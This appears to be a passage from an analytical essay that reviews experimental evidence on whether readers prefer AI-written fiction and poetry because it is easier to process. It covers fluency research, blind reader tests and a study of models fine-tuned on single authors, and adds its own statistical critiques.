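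People do not always give higher ratings to what is easier to process. Wöllner and colleagues averaged the gestures of 12 orchestral conductors and showed them as moving points of light. People tapped along with the averaged conductor more accurately and consistently than with the individual ones, so the average was easier to follow. They also found it more conventional, but they did not rate its quality significantly higher, and they found the individual conductors more expressive.

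Musical training can also affect whether people prefer what is typical. Reber and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices preferred typical chord progressions and experts did not. They suggest that training makes complex music easier to process, and that experts also consider norms of good taste, which may count against a simple piece even if they enjoy it. Repp's experienced listeners still ranked the average highly, so experience does not always remove the preference.

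### Needlessly long words

The best-known test for prose is Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4 percent admitted to having used complicated words to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, Oppenheimer took passages from six applications to study English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus. In a milder version he replaced only every third such word. Each of 71 students read one passage, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The average score fell from 0.67 for the original passages to −0.17 for the milder versions and −2.1 for the full ones.

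Automatic replacement also produces clumsy sentences, which readers might dislike even when the words are easy. Oppenheimer therefore reversed the procedure, using a similar rule to replace the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. If clumsiness were the problem, this should have lowered ratings too, but 85 students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, 39 students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation rated the author as more intelligent, whether they knew he was Descartes (6.5 versus 5.6) or not (4.7 versus 4.0).

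The statistics are weaker than they first appear. Oppenheimer reports the first experiment's result as significant at the 0.05 level, but under the usual test, the probability of a difference at least this large is about 0.09 if word length has no effect. The corresponding figures are about 0.06 for the Descartes experiment and 0.05 for the dissertation experiment. Since all three results point the same way, chance is unlikely to explain the whole set. The evidence that ease of reading caused the effect is more mixed. Difficulty of reading explained a significant part of the effect in the first experiment but not in the Descartes experiment.

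Another of Oppenheimer's experiments supports the idea that ease of reading matters more directly, because only the font changed. Readers judged an author less intelligent when the font was hard to read. In his last experiment, however, the text was hard to read for an obvious and irrelevant reason, and readers overcorrected and judged the author more favourably.

None of these students said how much they enjoyed the writing, and a reader can think an author intelligent but still find the book tedious. Juzek and Ward's participants slightly preferred abstracts with more words like "nuanced", which seems to conflict with Oppenheimer's result. A familiar scholarly word may be very easy to read and still sound impressive, whereas the longest synonym in a thesaurus is often one that nobody would use in that sentence.

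### Novelty and interest

Ease cannot be all that people want, because they do not like a single note better than a melody. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne found that liking often rises with complexity up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U. Reber and colleagues reply that people enjoy ease most when it surprises them. People expect a single note to be easy, and they know why it is, so its ease adds little pleasure. A rich melody that turns out to be easy to follow gives more pleasure, until further complexity makes it hard to follow. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a preference for either simple or complex things can now count as support.

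People can like novelty as well as typicality. Paul Hekkert and colleagues reported in 2003 that neither quality by itself predicted how much people liked consumer products, but that each did when the other was held constant. Of two equally typical chairs, for example, people would tend to choose the more novel one. Novel designs are usually untypical, so the two effects can offset each other. If novelty and typicality each had a correlation of only 0.1 with liking, and a correlation of −0.8 with each other, then by the formula given for the dot patterns each would have a correlation of 0.30 with liking when the other was held constant.

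*Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) starts from the same conflict in the literature, where many studies link liking to ease of processing and others link it to features that make things hard to process. It separates pleasure, which comes from a quick and automatic impression, from interest, which takes further effort. A design that is hard to process may give little pleasure at first, but it can become interesting if it becomes easier to process as the person thinks about it. If it stays difficult, the person is just confused. Interest therefore depends on time and motivation, and someone who looks briefly and moves on can feel pleasure but has little chance to become interested.

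### A difficult poem

"The Windhover", by the Victorian poet Gerard Manley Hopkins, begins "I caught this morning morning's minion, king-" and breaks the line in the middle of "kingdom". The reader has to work out that the speaker has seen a falcon and that "minion" means a favourite. "This morning I saw a falcon hovering in the wind" is much easier to understand. On the fluency account, a reader with half a minute to choose between the two will tend to choose the plain sentence. She might still come to love the poem if she goes back to it over the following month.

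Repetition may explain some of the change. Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, found that people came to like even complex pieces more as they heard them again. Notes on the poem may also have helped her. Chmiel and Schubert (2020), in *Imaginative Enrichment Produces Higher Preference for Unusual Music Than Historical Framing*, report mixed evidence on whether accompanying information makes people like music more, with some signs that it does when the music is very unusual. By the end of the month she reads the poem more easily than at first, so fluency has increased in a broad sense.

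But the plain sentence is still easier. If her liking depended only on how easy the words are, she would prefer the plain sentence at every reading. The fluency account can explain her change of mind only if her liking depends on how ease compares with what she expected. On a scale of ease from 0 to 10, a poem that she expected to be a 2 and that turns out to be a 5 exceeds her expectation by 3, while a plain sentence that she expected to be a 9 and that is a 9 only matches it. The surprise should wear off as she comes to expect a 5 from the poem, so it is a poor explanation of an attachment that lasts for years.

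Some of the difficulty also never goes away. Critics still disagree about whether "Buckle," late in Hopkins's poem, means to fasten together or to collapse. If she loves the poem partly for that word, ease cannot be the reason. Interest explains this better, since there is always something left to work out.

Slow judgements are not always better than quick ones. Reber and colleagues describe a study in which some people had to explain why they liked a poster before choosing one to take home. They later enjoyed their posters less than people who had chosen by instinct did. Reflection can lead people to pick what they can justify. The reader of Hopkins differs from them because she came to like the poem more by rereading it, and a test with a single reading cannot measure that.

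### From faces and music to stories

Things can be averaged only if their parts correspond, as the eyes in different faces do, or the notes in different performances of a sonata. If one pianist holds a note for 1.0 seconds and another for 1.4, the average is 1.2, which a third pianist might well play. But there is no average of a story that ends with a wedding and one that ends with a funeral. A language model produces one of the two endings, and at a low temperature it is usually the more common one, by the majority vote described earlier. Findings about averaged faces therefore do not apply directly to the endings of stories. They apply better to typical sentences and familiar kinds of plot, where the relevant finding is that people prefer prototypes.

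In the dot experiments, the researchers controlled what made a pattern typical, but readers' prototypes depend on what they have read. Someone who has read 200 detective novels expects a body in the first chapter, while someone who reads mostly lyric poetry may find it crude. A model's typical story depends on its training and may match neither reader's prototype. Lighthouse keepers called Elias are common in AI stories and rare in novels, so a reader who meets one for the first time may find him original.

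A mild liking for clear and familiar language in quick judgements seems most likely to carry over to reading. Reber and colleagues expect ease to have the greatest effect when people are not motivated to think hard, which probably describes many people who take a newspaper quiz. The effect of contrast on liking vanished after ten seconds, which is less time than it takes to read a passage, but readers spend only a fraction of a second on most words. Nobody has shown how the ease of reading each word adds up over a page or a novel.

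A story also has content, which dots and circles lack, and that content can affect readers far more strongly than ease of reading does. Fear for a character may outweigh any pleasure in smooth sentences, and an easy style can make a dull plot more obvious. The previous section's weak correlations between surprise and ratings fit this, although surprise is only a rough guide to how easy a person finds a text.

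## Blind tests with general readers

If people mildly like what is easy to read, ordinary readers who don't know who wrote a story should rate a language model's story slightly higher than a person's. Some experiments have found this. Others, including one that compared a model with untrained student writers, have found that readers get less absorbed in the model's stories.

### Stories that readers rated higher

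Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran the best-known experiment of 2026, using three short stories by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one story and rated its quality and how engaging and absorbing it was. An earlier version of the study, *Bot or not*, had 1,498 participants in this experiment, who also read one story each. The AI stories got higher ratings for quality and absorption.

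Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports an advantage for the AI stories of 6 percent in quality and 8 percent in engagement. How large that is depends on how much readers' ratings vary. Suppose the human stories averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, so that 6 percent is 0.3 points, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3. The difference would then be 0.23 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually describe as small. A randomly chosen reader of an AI story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a human story about 56 percent of the time.

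Sears and Weisberg told half of the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not it was true, so the experiment was not blind in the usual sense. Both human and AI stories carried both labels, so the labels cannot explain why the AI stories did better. People did give ratings about 3 percent higher when they believed that a person had written the story, according to Il Foglio. AI stories with a human label received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). If the effects of authorship and labeling add up, a truthfully labeled AI story would still score about 3 percent higher for quality than a truthfully labeled human story.

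Another 905 adults read one human and one AI story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right about 40 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in another. If roughly half of them took part in each, random guessing would nearly always give a result within five points of 50 percent, so the 40 percent result is unlikely to be chance. Readers in that experiment apparently shared an idea of human writing that misled them about these stories. People who said they knew AI well guessed better, but those who said they knew fiction well did not.

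Il Foglio quotes the psychologist Cameron Jones, who did not take part in the study, describing the models behind AI as a kind of average, inoffensive person who can appeal to almost anyone. This combines the second and third premises. Il Foglio also describes the AI stories as easier to understand, but the reported ratings cover quality, engagement and absorption, not ease of reading, so this is only a possible explanation of the result.

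### Poems, a newspaper quiz and four fantasy novelists

Porter and Machery's 2024 poetry experiment popularized the explanation that readers prefer AI poems because they are easier to understand. Participants took the famous poets' complexity as a sign of AI and, according to Dataconomy's *Readers pick ChatGPT over legendary poets* (2024), the plainness of the AI poems as a sign of a human author. Ease was the researchers' interpretation of a preference they had already found. Famous poems and plain imitations of them also differ in vocabulary, period and subject, any of which could have affected the ratings. The model was an early version of ChatGPT, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

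The New York Times quiz, which reportedly had 86,000 participants, used a much newer model. gentic.news' *AI Writing Surpasses Human Preference* (2026) reports that participants chose the AI passage 54 percent of the time overall. That is slightly higher than the average for the separate pairs, which is at most 53 percent because AI's share was 65 percent in one pair and no more than 50 percent in the other four. The two reports presumably used vote counts from different days. A share of 54 percent corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.14, if we treat each choice as a comparison of two ratings, and falls within the 50 to 62 percent that Chakrabarty and colleagues found when general readers judged writing quality. The quiz asked people which passage they preferred, not which was easier to read.

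The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence has run a similar contest twice on his blog. *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) describes the second, in which he and three other fantasy novelists, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, each wrote a very short story about a demon. Together the four have sold around 15 million books. ChatGPT wrote four more stories, at least one from a prompt that asked for about 350 words. Readers guessed whether a human or AI had written each story and gave it a star rating. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them was rated highest overall. As a group, readers were right about who wrote three of the stories, wrong about three and undecided on two.

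Lawrence reports that about 3,000 people voted on the authorship of the first story, but only 1,129 rated the last one. (PC Gamer, in *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, gives a total of only 964 voters.) Readers who dislike very short stories probably gave up first, which would have raised the ratings of the later stories. Judging by the answers readers posted, the human stories came first, second, sixth and eighth, so the dropout should have helped the human and AI stories about equally.

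A large majority thought Wurts's story was by AI. One commenter found the prose of the opening story, apparently hers, "byzantine" and hard to read, which resembles what happened to the famous poets. Another called the same story generic, so readers seem to have made the same mistake for different reasons. Lawrence did not ask how easy any story was to read.

Lawrence calls the test unscientific. He notes that the novelists usually write long series, so very short fiction is not what they do best. Several commenters agreed, and one who reads a lot of very short fiction thought none of the eight stories came close to good work in the form. The human stories may therefore have been flawed because their skilled writers had rarely practised the form. In Lawrence's first contest, two years earlier, the authors had done better on the whole. The reversal suggests that ChatGPT had improved, although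 the stories were different and the voters probably were too.

### Stories that readers found less absorbing

In most of these tests, the human texts came from established writers. If AI prose wins because human prose is flawed, it should win most easily against beginners. Appel and colleagues compared ChatGPT's stories with stories that students at a German university wrote for course credit. Each student had 50 minutes at a computer without internet access to write a story of at most 400 words that was "as entertaining as possible". The 100 topics included a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received the same topics and nearly the same instructions in September 2023.

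Ten of the first 100 students broke the instructions. Nine forgot the title and one wrote far too much. ChatGPT followed the instructions every time. The researchers replaced the ten stories with stories from ten new students, so the final set of student stories was slightly less flawed than the original set.

Even so, non-writers had written the human stories in a hurry, and the AI stories were less absorbing and no more entertaining. With 380 readers, the experiment had about a four in five chance of detecting a real difference of 0.29 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an AI advantage in entertainment of around 0.2. The result for entertainment therefore doesn't contradict a small advantage like the one in Sears and Weisberg's experiment. The absorption results do conflict, because Sears and Weisberg's participants found the AI stories more absorbing.

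The wording of the stories may partly explain why readers were less absorbed in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT used fewer personal pronouns than the students did, fewer words for time, space and movement, and more words for positive emotions. Pronouns help readers see whose point of view a scene is told from, and in a statistical analysis they accounted for the difference in absorption. But nobody tested whether adding pronouns to the AI stories would increase absorption, so they may only be a sign of something else, such as how closely the students followed one character. Appel and colleagues did not plan any measure of how easy the stories were to read.

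Two other researchers, Chu and Liu, got a similar result with different stories. They showed people either a human or a ChatGPT version of the same story, with a true or false label saying who wrote it, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*. In the magazine Down To Earth, they describe three experiments with three AI stories and more than 2,000 participants. People generally found the human stories more absorbing, whatever the label.

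Chu and Liu also measured how much readers mentally argued with a story. Absorbed readers usually argue less, so the less absorbing AI stories should have drawn more objections. They drew no more, and in several cases fewer. One explanation is that smooth stories contain less to object to, which would fit the first premise. But readers who don't care about a story may also not bother to argue with it. Chu and Liu could distinguish between these explanations by asking readers whether they had noticed implausible events and chosen to ignore them.

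Another experiment tested style more directly by editing the text. In the University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?*, Benjamin Johnson and three graduate students had ChatGPT write a story of about 1,000 words, then made a second version with the same plot but added metaphors, similes and vivid images. A preference for plain prose should have favored the unedited version, while readers who missed a human touch should have preferred the edited one. According to the headline, the difference may not matter to audiences. People read the story in about three minutes, or more than 300 words a minute, which is faster than most people usually read, so they may hardly have noticed the metaphors. ChatGPT also invented the plot used in both versions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred a story planned by a person.

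### Why 1,682 readers of six stories are not enough

Having many readers makes the ratings of these particular stories precise, but it doesn't make the stories more representative. If the question is whether people rate AI stories higher in general, the three human stories are only a sample of human writing, and the three AI stories are only a sample of what ChatGPT might have written. Either sample could happen to be unusually good or bad.

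Let $m$ be the number of stories of each kind and $n$ the number of people who read each kind, with one story per person. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the stories' true popularity, meaning the rating each would get from an unlimited number of readers, and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of ratings among people who read the same story. The difference between the two average ratings then has a standard error of

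$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_s^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n}}$$

More readers shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. As an illustration, let $\sigma_s$ be 0.4 points on a seven-point scale and $\sigma_e$ be 1.2, which together give about the same overall spread of 1.3 assumed earlier:

| Stories of each kind | Readers in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 168 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1,682 | 0.33 |
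| 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 1,682 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 380 | 0.14 |

In an experiment with three stories of each kind, an AI advantage of 0.3 points is smaller than one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Ignoring the differences between stories would give a standard error of 0.06 for 1,682 readers and make the same advantage look practically certain. Appel and colleagues used 100 stories of each kind and fewer than a quarter as many readers, and their design is more than twice as precise as the one with three stories.

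The real value of $\sigma_s$ may differ, and it may be smaller for AI stories than for human ones, since trained models tend to write similar stories. Sears and Weisberg also matched their stories by theme, so if a popular theme raises the ratings of both stories in a pair, its effect cancels out in the comparison. But there are still only three pairs. Even if the AI story won all three, the result could be due to chance, because one side or the other would win all three a quarter of the time if each pair were decided by a coin toss.

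Results in the New York Times quiz varied widely from one pair of texts to another. With 86,000 participants, the sampling error for a single pair is about a third of a percentage point, yet the AI's share ranged from 44 percent to 65 percent, with the highest share in the Sagan pair. If we treat the five pairs as a sample of similar pairs, the uncertainty in their average is about ten percentage points in either direction. Without the Sagan pair, the human writers would have been slightly ahead. With other writers, the overall result could easily have gone either way.

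Lawrence's contest has the same weakness. Even if the novelists' stories and ChatGPT's did not generally differ, the AI stories would have a higher average half the time, and one of them would come first half the time. Chu and Liu used only three AI stories, so their finding that readers were less absorbed in the AI stories is no more general than the results that favour AI.

One popular story is enough to show that a model can write something many people like. Similarly, six stories give fairly good support to Weisberg's conclusion that ChatGPT can write stories people consider at least as good as human ones. The broader claim that people tend to prefer AI stories requires many stories by many writers.

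### Borrowed ideas, short texts and older models

Several experiments gave the model a human idea to work from. For the newspaper quiz, Claude saw the original passage and wrote its own version. Chu and Liu prompted ChatGPT with descriptions of stories from published studies, and Sears and Weisberg's AI stories had themes similar to those of the human ones. This makes the comparison more controlled, because a dull subject affects both versions. But it leaves out much of a writer's skill in finding something worth writing about. If the human version has an error or an awkward passage, the model can keep the idea and write better sentences.

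However, borrowed ideas do not seem to determine the results. Chu and Liu's ChatGPT stories used borrowed ideas and were still less absorbing. Lawrence gave ChatGPT only a subject and sometimes a style, and its stories did well. Appel and colleagues also supplied only a topic, but their AI stories did no better than the students'.

All the texts were short. Lawrence chose very short stories to test the models near the length at which they begin to fail. He is confident that people would prefer the novelists if each side wrote 20,000 words, but he couldn't find enough readers to test this. Short stories also leave little room for continuity errors, so the AI's advantage in consistency may matter less. Greater length could therefore help either side, depending on whose story becomes inconsistent first.

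The age of the models matters most for the results that went against AI. Appel and colleagues generated their stories with GPT-3.5 in September 2023, shortly after Lawrence's first contest, which the human authors won. ChatGPT was ahead in his second contest, in 2025. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a current model might write more absorbing stories for the same 100 topics. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment, which would require only new AI stories and new readers because the student stories already exist.

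### Stories and messages meant to help

People also use AI for encouragement and emotional support, where a smooth, inoffensive style might help more than it does in fiction. The evidence here is also mixed. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* measured people's empathy for personal stories written by humans and by AI. When the researchers took both kinds of story from existing collections and did not reveal who wrote them, people felt slightly more empathy for the human stories than for the AI ones (average scores of 4.01 and 3.83, $d$ = 0.24).

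The result reversed when ChatGPT wrote a new story based on the one the participant had told. It scored 4.30, compared with 3.96 for a human story from the collection, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The ChatGPT story probably scored higher because it suited the reader, since nobody had written the human story with this participant in mind. Its advantage was no longer significant when the researchers disclosed who or what had written each story.

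People may also prefer AI output because a model can write a new text for each of them within seconds, unlike a writer who publishes one story for everyone. This reason is separate from the one in the four-step argument, and a personalized text may even be less typical than an ordinary story because it follows the details of one person's life. The blind tests of fiction exclude this advantage because they give many readers the same text.

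*Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* tested messages for people trying to lose weight. In the first round, participants rated the human messages clearly higher. In the second, the AI messages improved by 0.48 standard deviations, while the human messages did not improve. Participants mistook half of the AI messages for human ones but still found the human messages slightly more helpful ($d = 0.15$). They rated 88 percent of the human messages and 82 percent of the AI messages at least "somewhat helpful." The reported results cover helpfulness, not how easy the messages were to read.

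### How much ease of reading could explain

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants saw pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by AI, and said which they found easier to read. They chose the human text about 30 percent of the time. This supports the idea that readers find AI prose easier to read, but the researchers did not report which text people liked more.

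A rough calculation shows how strong a taste for ease would have to be to explain a result like that of the newspaper quiz. Suppose the AI text is the easier one in 70 percent of pairs, and readers choose the easier text with probability $p$, whoever wrote it. They will then choose the AI text with probability

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

If readers have no preference for ease, $p$ is 0.5 and the result is a tie. A share of 54 percent requires a $p$ of 0.6, which is a mild preference: readers choose the easier text six times out of ten. The 65 percent for Claude's version of Sagan would require a $p$ of almost 0.88, so something else probably helped that passage. The calculation combines different texts and different readers, and shows only that ease could account for an advantage of a few percentage points.

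AI text is not always so much easier to read, though. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated AI articles only slightly more readable than human ones, with averages of 5.55 and 5.43 ($d$ of 0.17), and did not find their language significantly simpler. The AI articles had larger advantages in how well the headline fitted ($d$ of 0.64), how adequately the article covered its subject (0.37), and punctuation and sentence structure (0.31). Correctness and completeness seem to have mattered more to these readers than ease. The first premise also predicts correct punctuation and sentence structure, since most writers agree on such things.

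None of these experiments reports both how easy a story was to read and how much the same readers liked it. Researchers could ask readers to rate both for 100 pairs of stories, then check whether the AI stories' advantage disappears in pairs that readers find equally easy. But a story might seem easy because it is well constructed. In a stronger test, editors would simplify the sentences of some human stories without changing the plot, and researchers would check whether more readers then prefer them to the AI versions.

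*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* also provides some evidence on Read's suspicion that people like smooth prose because they take it for human. Participants tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text, which usually led them to the wrong answer. Those who learned after each guess whether they were right came to rely on this assumption less. If Read is right, they should also have come to like readable prose less. Researchers could test this by asking participants, before and after the feedback, which text in each pair they would rather read.

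## Expert readers and models fine-tuned on one author

Most of the readers in these blind tests had no training in literature, and the models wrote much as they usually do. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed the same excerpts to expert and general readers, and also tested models trained further on a single author's books. This training made the prose less like standard AI prose, and readers liked it more, which a general taste for typical text does not obviously explain.

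The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney. For each task, a writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage, then turned the summary into an excerpt in the author's voice. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Three writers imitated each author, and the researchers paired each of the 150 human excerpts with an AI excerpt on the same content.

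The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained the copy to turn each summary back into the original passage. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the example answers are one author's prose. The researchers left the test passage out of the training data.

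The 28 writers then served as the expert readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people in Britain and the United States. For quality, readers saw two excerpts and picked the better-written one. For style, they also saw the author's original and picked the excerpt closer to it. The March 2026 version of the study includes 10,920 of these blind judgements.

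### What the odds ratios mean

The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread because each judgement enters the calculation twice, once for the AI excerpt and once for the human one. If readers pick the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the odds in favour of the AI excerpt are $p/(1-p)$ and the odds in favour of the human one are $(1-p)/p$. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

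$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The square root of the odds ratio gives the odds that readers pick the AI excerpt. After fine-tuning, the odds ratio for quality among general readers was 5.42, and its square root is 2.33, so they picked the AI excerpt about 70 percent of the time. The experts' odds ratio of 1.87 corresponds to 58 percent.

When the models worked from the prompt alone, the odds ratios for quality were 1.82 among general readers and 0.13 among experts, or about 57 and 27 percent. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' preference for human text as six- to eight-fold, counting both style and quality. The odds that an expert picked the human excerpt were in fact between 2.5 and 2.8 to one. The paper's own estimates of how often readers picked each model's text agree with this conversion:

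| | Quality, experts | Quality, general readers | Style, experts | Style, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

Experts rejected some models' prompted text more than others'. Their 43 percent preference for Claude's on quality is within the margin of error of a tie. Fine-tuning also changed the experts' view of quality far more than the general readers'. From prompted to fine-tuned GPT-4o, preference rose from 19 to 58 percent among experts and only from 62 to 70 percent among general readers. The prompted and fine-tuned figures are not strictly comparable, because the prompted excerpts imitated 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30 of them.

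The study has thousands of judgements but only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one per author. That is still enough to rule out a few lucky texts as the explanation. If we treat the 30 authors as a sample of similar authors, the AI's average share of the quality judgements is 68 percent, give or take about five points. But seven-eighths of those judgements came from general readers. Experts preferred the AI in 58 percent of their 270 judgements, with a margin of about six points that accounts for differences between readers but not between texts. It is therefore less certain that experts in general would prefer the fine-tuned model.

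### Clichés and overwriting

One of the 50 authors was Tony Tulathimutte, and the passage to imitate was about a man called Kant who comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows. He expects disaster but gets mild approval. In GPT-4o's prompted version, the following weeks "stretched out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three experts who compared it with a human version for quality preferred the human one. Two objected to the spaghetti simile, and two to a comparison with tarot cards. One also complained that the ending explains what the reader has just seen.

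Writers had made similar complaints about earlier models. *Fabula* (2026) lists repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, overly moralistic endings.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured each excerpt's cliché density, the percentage of its words that belong to stock phrases. They had Claude list the phrases, and two of the researchers checked the lists. The team also ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. It flagged 97 percent of the prompted AI excerpts, 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

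When the AI text came from prompting alone, experts were less likely to pick text with a higher Pangram score. Cliché density statistically accounted for 16.4 percent of this link. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning won the experts over by removing mannerisms such as clichés.

The analysis is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Pangram gave most human excerpts a score near 0 and most prompted AI excerpts a score near 1, so its score is almost a label for who wrote the text. Moving from 0 to 1 has an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, the same as AI authorship itself. The 16.4 percent is therefore roughly the share of the experts' preference for human writing that is associated with clichés. Cliché density and two other measured features together account for 25.4 percent, which leaves about three-quarters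 unexplained. After fine-tuning, nearly all the scores are close to 0, so there is little variation for clichés to explain.

Clichés probably do put experts off, but experts also disliked the comparison of weeks to overcooked spaghetti, because it was strained. Hardly anyone makes that comparison, so it is not a cliché, and a model of ordinary human prose would presumably assign it a low probability. Experts therefore rejected prompted text partly because some of it was odd by human standards, as the overuse of "nuanced" is.

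General readers did not penalise text that looked like AI. For quality, they slightly favoured it.

All three models date from 2024, so these complaints may apply less to newer models. Newer models roughly matched human writers in the blind test by Tutone and colleagues, but those writers were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the 28 writers in this study would do against a current model.

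### How much readers agreed

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P$ is how often two readers of the same pair agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the quality of prompted text, it was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Two general readers would pick the same excerpt about 55 percent of the time, when chance alone would give about 51 percent.

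Such low agreement means that general readers' choices depended little on the particular excerpts they compared. Their 2,850 judgements still favoured AI overall by more than chance could easily produce. A kappa of 0.08 implies that the AI's share varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points around its average of 57 percent. If these shares follow a bell curve, a large group of general readers would have favoured the human excerpt in roughly three pairs out of ten.

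Experts agreed more, perhaps partly because they had similar educations. One of them later said that students on these programmes arrive having read "all the same books". Experts do not always agree this well. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites an earlier test in which their agreement on story quality ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the question.

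### The reasons readers gave

Two of the three researchers examined readers' reasons in a follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). It uses the same writing task and the same 28 experts, with 131 general readers. Its figures look more dramatic: experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of cases with prompting, and the AI text in 62.2 percent after fine-tuning. But these are majority votes among the three experts who judged each pair, and a majority vote exaggerates a preference. If three people each pick an excerpt with probability $p$, independently of one another, the chance that it wins the vote is

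$$p^2(3-2p)$$

With $p$ at 73 percent this gives 82 percent, and with $p$ at 58 percent it gives 62 percent. The follow-up's figures are therefore about what we would expect from the first paper's, so they should not count as a second confirmation.

The general readers' explanations fit the third premise well. They often praised an excerpt because it "flows well" or was "easier to follow". One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and were more likely to discuss the narrator's point of view, a character's inner life or a particular image. For example, two experts independently objected to over-explanation in an imitation of Annie Ernaux, and one noted that the narrator spells out a class difference the scene already shows.

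However, the wording of the question had suggested some of these reasons. Readers were told to consider coherence, effectiveness and fluency, defined as "natural and smooth writing", so those who mentioned flow may just have been answering the question. Both groups saw the same wording, so it cannot explain why they answered so differently, but it may have raised the AI's share in both.

It is also unclear whether the AI text was easier to read. Across all 330 excerpts, texts that looked more like AI had slightly lower scores for reading ease (a correlation of −0.23). Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign of simpler syntax, but on the usual scales a lower score means harder text. These scores are based mostly on syllable counts and sentence lengths, so they may not reflect the clear organisation that readers praised.

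Experts may also prefer prose that is easy to read. Some weeks after the test, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers about the AI excerpts that they and others had preferred. One reported "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having picked the easier text over the more original one. Another said that judging short passages without context favours whatever seems smoother at first glance. Both had just learned that they had picked AI text, which gave them a motive to blame their criteria.

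*The Reader is the Metric* found a similar division among 101 readers of 1,471 stories. The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and swings in emotion, and trained one model per reader to predict that reader's choices from these features. One group, mostly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave most weight to how themes and emotions develop. But the experts and non-experts had read different collections of stories, so differences between the stories may explain part of the division. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem because both of their groups read the same pairs.

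### When the human version is the easy one

The fine-tuned model's version of Kant's email is much stranger than the prompted one. It describes his delay in terms of how computers retry failed messages, gives him several absurd future selves, and compares his friends' replies to a "turbocharged Like button". The human version describes the same events plainly and in order.

All three experts now chose the AI excerpt for quality. One praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", and another found the human version distant and too explanatory. A general reader preferred the human version because it was clear, but found the AI version hard to grasp and had to read it twice.

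In this pair, the general reader chose the human text because it was easier to read, as the third premise predicts. Two of the experts chose the AI's text, largely for the kind of oddity that a machine should lack under the first two premises. Across all three pairs for Tulathimutte, the AI won 56 percent of the quality judgements, among its lower results.

The contrast also shows that the smoothness of AI prose depends on the model's most recent training. Post-training makes a model's continuations of professional fiction flatter, but a few hours of further training on one author's books can apparently undo much of that, at least in 450-word passages.

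### Two readings of the result

Readers may not want typical text for its own sake. General readers may have liked the prompted excerpts for other qualities, such as clear organisation, and put up with the mannerisms. Fine-tuning removed the mannerisms, so both groups liked the prose more. If so, the third premise is wrong about typicality, though it may still be right about ease.

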